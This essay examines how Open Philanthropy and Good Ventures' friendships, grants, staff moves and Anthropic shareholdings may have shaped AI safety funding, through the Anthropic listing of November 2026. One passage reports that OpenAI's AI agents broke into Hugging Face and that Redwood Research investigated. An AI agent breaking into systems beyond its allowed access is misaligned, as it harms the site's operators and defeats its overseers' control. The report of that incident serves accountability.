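### Friendship, money and trust in the labs

Habryka's October 2024 comment was a reply to Michael Dickens, whose argument is closer to Elmore's. Dickens wrote that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to do anything to stop the AI companies, or to fund anyone who tried. He pointed to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and to friendships between senior people at the two organisations. He cited the economist Bryan Caplan in arguing that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money.

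Dickens did not mention any grant application of his own. About a year earlier he had considered Open Philanthropy the gold standard for this kind of analysis, and he still thought it was probably good on other causes. However, he offered only a "sense" that it could not be trusted on AI, and gave no example of a grant that friendship had changed.

Another commenter in the thread did not mind Open Philanthropy playing politics, but said they had seen it try to block or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk plainly to policymakers. As the commenter understood it, Open Philanthropy's stated reason was that the messengers were too inexperienced and could do damage. The commenter granted that few people know both AI and Washington well, but thought Open Philanthropy had repeatedly struck the wrong balance. They added that the blocking had eased over time.

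The same commenter also blamed "a bias toward trusting labs" for the field's focus on responsible scaling policies. These are voluntary commitments by labs to test their models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities appear. The commenter said Open Philanthropy's leaders had steered many talented people towards this work and away from binding rules.

Such a bias can operate without anyone acting in bad faith. In a later discussion of advocacy funding, one forum member said that Open Philanthropy's leaders were sincere, and compared them to newspaper owners who hire journalists who already share their outlook. This seems the most plausible way for the ties to have mattered. Someone who knows and respects people at Anthropic will more readily trust its voluntary commitments, and will then see less need for a campaign to stop the company. But the cause could also run the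 other way, since people who already think labs can be responsible are more likely to befriend those who run them.

The dispute intensified again in 2026, when Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI for 13 years, called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster. He also said that effective altruism often functioned as a source of staff for Anthropic, and that people around Open Philanthropy had encouraged a habit of sounding reassuring about AI risk. He still thought effective altruism had probably reduced the risk overall, though he was very unsure.

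Bensinger gave his account of the advice Karnofsky had left out in 2017. He said that MIRI privately voiced early scepticism about OpenAI and was told that it was crucial to support Altman and Elon Musk because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was untrustworthy. He said people also saw OpenAI's short-term need for cash as a chance to buy board seats. This supports the critics who thought OpenAI needed the $30 million, but it is one side's recollection. It comes from MIRI, which had received large Open Philanthropy grants and, by Habryka's account, later could not get any.

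The replies he quoted dealt mainly with public communication and hardly defended the OpenAI grant. One opponent said that Open Philanthropy was careful with its wording and that Dario Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance of things going very badly. In the opponent's view, most of the field was sensibly pursuing several strategies, while MIRI and PauseAI attacked every strategy but their own. The opponent also held MIRI responsible for helping to start the AI boom. Bensinger called this a myth, and asked how his criticism of Anthropic could sabotage anyone's research. He had a point, but criticism can still drive away a group's allies, which seems to have been the opponent's real worry.

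### Muehlhauser's defence

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, answered the critics on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2024. He began by saying that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, often because it was the wrong funder or had other priorities that quarter. Outsiders therefore couldn't infer the reason from the refusal itself, and he said most of the guesses he had heard were wrong.

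His team also advised more than 20 other donors. In the previous year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some groups that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. He described Good Ventures as among the most flexible of the AI funders his team advised.

Muehlhauser was more critical of the labs than Elmore's account suggests. He wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks to humanity and taking inadequate precautions. Several grantees regularly criticised the leading companies in official communications, though he thought this happened too rarely. Groups that Open Philanthropy had directed money to also regularly advocated policies that nearly all the frontier companies seemed to oppose. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI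 posed catastrophic risks at all.

He said Open Philanthropy made few advocacy grants because it was very uncertain about which AI risks were most serious and what would reduce them, a reason unrelated to Anthropic. It therefore mostly paid to train people and produce basic knowledge, and spent less on campaigns for particular measures. In another post he wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so loudly, because political will was the main thing missing. But he thought most concrete progress, including the labs' own safety policies, came from people working for years behind the scenes. This strategy is coherent, but it relies on the voluntary commitments that the critics say Open Philanthropy trusts too much.

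Muehlhauser conceded that some organisations would rather have funders without Good Ventures' and Open Philanthropy's connections to particular grantees or AI companies. For those organisations the ties were a drawback even if they never biased a decision, because a group that wants to be seen as independent of the labs may have to do without the field's largest source of money. Similarly, Habryka said that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest involving one of the funder's staff. As a result, he said, it used up money from other donors that independent groups also needed.

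Habryka replied that the advice to other donors made little difference. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser himself had said that the other donors declined most of its recommendations. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his own team, and pointed to a pooled fund in which Good Ventures had supplied only about a fifth of the money.

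Habryka calculated that the fund's other donors were giving about $20 million a year, and he credited Open Philanthropy with half of that. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so it would take three such funds to bring Good Ventures' share of the total down to about 95%, and he knew of no others. He is probably right about the overall share, but it covers every cause, and Open Philanthropy had given far more to global health than to AI. Habryka accepted that the share could be substantially lower in AI policy, the area that matters to a group like PauseAI.

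Muehlhauser and Habryka also disagreed about right-of-centre work. When asked, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of it, but said the limits were much narrower than Habryka had claimed. He said other donors had millions of dollars available, but good projects were in short supply. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could run such projects.

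Muehlhauser later posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the labs. Habryka noticed that some came from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, which he did not think Open Philanthropy funded. Muehlhauser agreed that a colleague had included its two writers by mistake. The other critics on the list still count against the claim that grantees had to keep quiet, but the list cannot show how many others held back.

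### Which advocates got money

The closure of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in 2025 is the best-documented test of these explanations. CAIP lobbied Congress for mandatory audits of the most advanced AI systems, backed by a government office that could block a release. It wanted the government to be able to impose a pause but did not call for one. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years.

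In May 2025 CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that the group had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy was one of eight funders that had turned it down. None had given him a specific criticism. They said that other opportunities looked better, that politics no longer seemed an effective route, or that third parties had advised against funding it.

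The largest funder in the field refused to fund CAIP, which wanted binding rules on Anthropic and OpenAI. That could support a suspicion that the labs influenced the decision. But MIRI, a fierce critic of the labs, was also among the eight that said no, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP partly with money from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor.

CAIP had problems of its own. It started with four volunteers who had no political experience, and a former employee later wrote that it had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable roles. One of its founders, Thomas Larsen, left within a year. When a commenter suggested that funders had lost confidence because of these problems, Green-Lowe agreed that this was the most important part of the story, though he thought funders had given the problems far too much weight. He had a strong motive to blame someone outside CAIP, since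 the refusals were about to close it, but he did not conclude that the labs were responsible.

Another reader, who worked in government relations, suggested that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their donors, such as Politico's, might have scared funders away. That would be a drawback of Open Philanthropy's ties to the labs, because those ties were much of what made the stories persuasive. But the reader did not know whether the coverage had affected any decision about CAIP.

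Lobbying was poorly funded across the whole field. The former CAIP employee estimated that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or roughly $20 million out of $800 million a year, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. The estimate is rough because many grants are private. Only one of Open Philanthropy's publicly listed grants seemed to fund direct advocacy. It was a significant contribution from Good Ventures to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group with experienced policy staff that works on both present harms and catastrophic risks. The Long-Term Future Fund and Founders Pledge, which also give to AI safety, seemed to have funded no direct advocacy groups.

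American tax law explains part of this. Donations to organisations whose main work is lobbying are not tax-deductible, and many foundations cannot make them. Good Ventures still contributed, so the law did not always prevent it from doing so. Its contribution also suggests that Open Philanthropy would support lobbying when it trusted the people doing it, which fits the complaint that it kept rejecting advocates as inexperienced.

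On 1 October 2025, Good Ventures relaxed some of its limits on what it would fund. Open Philanthropy announced in the *An update from Good Ventures* thread that the foundation would now consider work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some research on humanity's long-term future. The foundation would judge the last two case by case. Open Philanthropy did not think any of this was a huge change. Habryka had complained about these areas, so the change supports his view that the donor's preferences had ruled them out. The announcement did not mention campaigns for a pause.

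## Staff moves to Anthropic and the donors' shares in it, up to December 2026

Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, worked, in January 2025, before Good Ventures relaxed its limits that October. Fortune (2025) reported the hire the following month. He joined to work on responsible scaling, the kind of voluntary commitment that critics thought Open Philanthropy trusted too much. The move is consistent with his 2017 argument for getting close to the labs.

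Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until 2024 while leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. As a director, he owed duties to the company while also helping decide which groups had money to press for rules on it.

Karnofsky's new job could not bias Open Philanthropy's later grants directly, because he no longer approved them. The harder problem is that remaining grantmakers who might want to work at Anthropic one day have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and that reason gets stronger each time a respected colleague moves there.

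### Carlsmith's answers to the objections

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since early 2019 and later led the team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. He showed press staff at both organisations his long post about the decision before publishing it, but said he spoke only for himself.

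Carlsmith first considered the charge that Anthropic does more harm than good by intensifying the race between labs, bringing dangerous AI sooner and eventually deploying it. He thought the company was probably good for the world. In his view, a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation, and Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He felt worse about the current landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he was less sure than he wanted to be.

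That thought experiment removes Anthropic but changes nothing else. If competition from Anthropic made OpenAI and Google move faster, a world without it would also have slower rivals, and the comparison would be much closer. Carlsmith's fallback was that the company's overall effect did not settle the matter for him, because a safety researcher can do good inside a harmful institution, and he knew people doing so at places he considered much worse. This may well be right for one person, but each such hire also makes the lab a little more capable and respectable, and a funder choosing a strategy has to count their combined effect.

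Other critics think the priority should be restraining AI development, ideally through enforceable global agreements, and that people can best work on this from outside the companies that would resist it. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important but did not want to rely on it alone, because most forms of restraint only provide more time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He added that labs can help bring about restraint, for instance by publishing evidence of danger. That depends on a company being willing to support rules that would cost it money, and the critics doubt that one would.

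People worry that Anthropic already employs too many of those who work on AI safety, which could produce groupthink, discourage criticism of the company and leave the field exposed if Anthropic goes wrong. Carlsmith called this a real concern and mostly conceded the point. He thought his particular role was better done at Anthropic than elsewhere, but otherwise said he was "biting the bullet".

Before accepting, he had negotiated what he could say publicly. Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he was not speaking for the company. He would also keep its communications staff informally updated on what he planned to write about AI. He recognised that informal pressure could still restrict him, and said he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. These terms are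 better than a blanket ban, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he has held back.

Carlsmith also worried that equity would make him less willing to push for things that hurt Anthropic commercially. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and noted that he already owned other stocks that rise and fall with AI. A year later the problem was much bigger. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring after the company's November 2026 stock market listing. Until then, they had a large personal stake in the share price and could do little to protect themselves if it fell.

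His last concern was that joining would endorse Anthropic more than he intended. He admitted that it was a kind of endorsement, because he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some of its competitors'. But he thought that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in that. In his view, no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try with current knowledge. He did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own now, but he thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

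The post makes it hard to accuse Carlsmith of hiding his views. It does less to address Hoffman's worry about unintended endorsement, because most people who learn that a senior Open Philanthropy researcher joined Anthropic will not read several thousand words on why the move was only a partial endorsement.

Carlsmith said as he joined Anthropic that the company might help cause human extinction. This also complicates Holly Elmore's view that Open Philanthropy's staff served Anthropic's interests, since an employee protecting the company would be unlikely to say so. Yet Carlsmith supports a halt to superintelligence in principle while working for a company that is trying to build it. For Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, sincere people who agree about the danger and still join the labs may be a greater obstacle than cynics, because they make the work look compatible with taking the danger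 seriously.

### Moskovitz's shares and the listing

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and served as a board observer, attending board meetings without a vote. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, made the investment themselves, and Open Philanthropy did not recommend it as a grant, but the couple also funded most of Open Philanthropy's work.

The charge of speeding up AI is more serious here than it was for the 2017 grant, because Moskovitz helped start a new frontier lab, while OpenAI already existed when Good Ventures funded it. Anthropic may have been able to raise the money elsewhere, though. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, later invested $500 million in Anthropic, about four times the whole 2021 round. But Anthropic was already running by then, so the investment does not prove that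 someone would have replaced Moskovitz at the start.

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit. Tuna said this would return any large gain to philanthropy and dispel the perception of a conflict of interest. Their spokesman later declined to name the nonprofit.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, and raised more than $80 billion. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a statement from Moskovitz that The New York Times published that day. He said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should slow down.

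The statement is plausible as an account of what he wanted in 2021, since he had been giving to AI safety for years, but it reflects poorly on the results. He himself described Anthropic as racing along with everyone else. An early investor who had attended board meetings was now asking for a slowdown through a newspaper, which suggests that private persuasion had not been enough.

The statement also weakens the simplest conflict-of-interest charge, because someone whose main aim was to protect the share price would not call for a slowdown on the day of the listing. But he gave up little by making it. A better test would be whether the couple's money now goes to the campaigns and legislation that could make the labs slow down.

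### Why giving away the profit leaves a conflict

After the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna will not get personally richer if Anthropic does well, which removes the most obvious reason for them to favour it. The nonprofit still will, though, and the causes the couple support may receive more money as a result. Anyone who cares about those causes has a reason to hope the shares rise, including grantmakers who own none.

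The strength of that reason depends on the size of the stake and where it is held. Bass (2026), a critic who has called for a congressional investigation of Anthropic, wrote on social media in September that the shares were in the Good Ventures foundation, had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and made up most of its portfolio. The amount is plausible, since the Times also put the stake in the billions, but the location is less certain. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives total assets of $7.94 billion for June 2024, but that was before the transfer, so it doesn't show whether the foundation now holds the shares. The figure does cast doubt on "most", because a $7.7 billion stake would be slightly less than half the portfolio if the foundation's other assets had kept their value.

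Good Ventures disbursed $377 million to charity in the year to June 2024. If Bass is right about the size of the stake and where it is held, its $7.7 billion would cover about 20 years of giving at that rate. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which for this stake would be $385 million, slightly more than the foundation gave that year. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the foundation $770 million, or about two years of giving.

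A campaign that succeeded in pausing AI development would probably cause a much larger fall than that. The transfer leaves this conflict in place, and it most affects the kind of advocacy that Open Philanthropy had been slow to fund. But it is only an incentive, and Open Philanthropy had favoured research and training long before the stake was worth billions.

There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the shares as a hedge. If AI progresses quickly, both the danger and Anthropic's value grow, so a safety funder has more money when it needs it most. If AI disappoints, the fund shrinks, but the problem is less urgent. The hedge fails in one important case, when making the world safer requires a lab to lose value. To avoid that, the nonprofit could sell steadily and spread the money across other investments, now that the shares trade publicly.

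### Do the evaluators depend on this money?

Bass's larger claim is that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot judge Anthropic fairly because it depends on organisations that would lose their funding if Anthropic failed. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

That conclusion goes well beyond his argument. By his own account, the money passes from the couple's shares through their foundation and then other organisations before it reaches METR. Anthropic controls none of those steps and could not cut METR off after a bad report. The foundation's recent grants do not clearly support him either. Kindora, a website that profiles funders, uses tax filings to list 50 of the largest, each worth about $1.5 million or more, and none went to METR. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Habryka said had avoided Open Philanthropy's money.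 Smaller grants or indirect support could still matter to METR, so this evidence counts against a simple dependence but does not rule out a weaker one.

Other AI safety groups do rely on Good Ventures. The same list includes grants to MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and to the think tank RAND. But Good Ventures also funds malaria nets, vaccine research and farm animal welfare, so it is misleading to say its main purpose is to spread fear about AI.

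Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is a clearer case of an investigator with ties to the funder. OpenAI brought it in to examine how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (the renamed Open Philanthropy), according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The couple own no part of OpenAI, so harsh findings would not have reduced the value of their holdings. If anything, Redwood would be biased against OpenAI, since harm to OpenAI could help Anthropic. OpenAI presumably knew who funded Redwood and chose it anyway.

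Stan argues more broadly that independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on how much the labs are worth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Nan Ransohoff, who runs the public goods team at the payments company Stripe, had made a similar estimate of $37 billion in May. Both figures are projections from share prices, and only Anthropic had gone public by late November.

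Anthropic's people could soon matter more to the field than Moskovitz does. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which Pollard valued at $112 billion at the listing price, or 14 times Good Ventures' total assets in June 2024. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and, with the OpenAI Foundation, one of the two main channels through which observers expected the new money to flow.

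This would reverse the relationship of 2017, when Open Philanthropy paid for a place inside a lab. Within a few years, people who run a lab could be paying for much of what Coefficient Giving does. Habryka had complained that the grantmaker relied too heavily on one couple. Money from Anthropic's founders and staff would solve that problem but create a new dependence, on donors many of whom run or work for a company that AI safety groups are supposed to watch. Berger told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and the same reasoning applies to letting them choose which watchdogs to fund.

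Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected to the concentration of so much wealth among people sympathetic to one movement. His complaint is about effective altruism in general, but it is also a reason to doubt that thousands of new donors will make thousands of independent judgments, since many of them will share an employer, a social circle and an investment.

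Charities have seen such a fortune vanish before, when FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's stake in Anthropic eventually sold for $884 million, which went to repay customers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that potential recipients of Anthropic money, including Coefficient Giving, had FTX very much in mind. Anthropic is a real business with large revenues, so the comparison is about relying on one source of wealth rather than about fraud. That reliance is still a considerable danger. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had slipped towards $1 trillion by 28 November. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion, a third less than at the listing.

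### What influence did the ties bring?

Anthropic has done many things that a safety funder would want. It had a safety team before it had a product, and it warned investors in its listing prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. But its founders had left OpenAI largely because they thought it took safety too lightly. They already held that view when Moskovitz invested, so the company's early caution is poor evidence that he influenced it.

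Open Philanthropy may have affected Anthropic more by paying to train people who later worked there than through any investment or board role. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which Open Philanthropy had funded for years. Those employees also helped build some of the world's most capable AI systems, so anyone who credits Open Philanthropy with Anthropic's caution should also hold it partly responsible for Anthropic's speed.

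Their influence may also be shrinking. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Some outside researchers have turned against it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human involvement. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September over safety.

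Anthropic answers that it wants a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety and the most careful company shows that caution can be profitable. Its critics reply that this works only if the company stays near the front, and that companies trying to stay there make the race dangerous. Neither Adler nor Carlsmith can speak for the whole field, but the break matters for the funder's strategy because a tie to Anthropic once helped a grantmaker's standing with AI safety researchers and now damages it with some of them.

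Shares might have given the couple some power to resist investors who put profit first. When a reader of Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei with someone more interested in profit, another reader described the obstacle as they understood it in November 2024. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, controlled three of the five board seats. But a supermajority of voting shareholders could first change the trust's powers, so sympathetic investors might be able to block such a move. The couple's former stake would add little to that vote, since $7.7 billion is about half of one percent of the company at the listing valuation.

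The clearest recent case of Anthropic slowing down came on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Moskovitz had publicly asked for a slowdown 11 days earlier. The timing suggests he may have influenced the decision, but protesters, a former employee and outside researchers had been asking for the same thing, and Amodei said the delay was to improve security and alignment. Crediting Moskovitz would require more specific evidence, such as a record that he raised the delay with Anthropic's leaders before they decided on it. The delay also falls well short of his request that every frontier lab stop racing.
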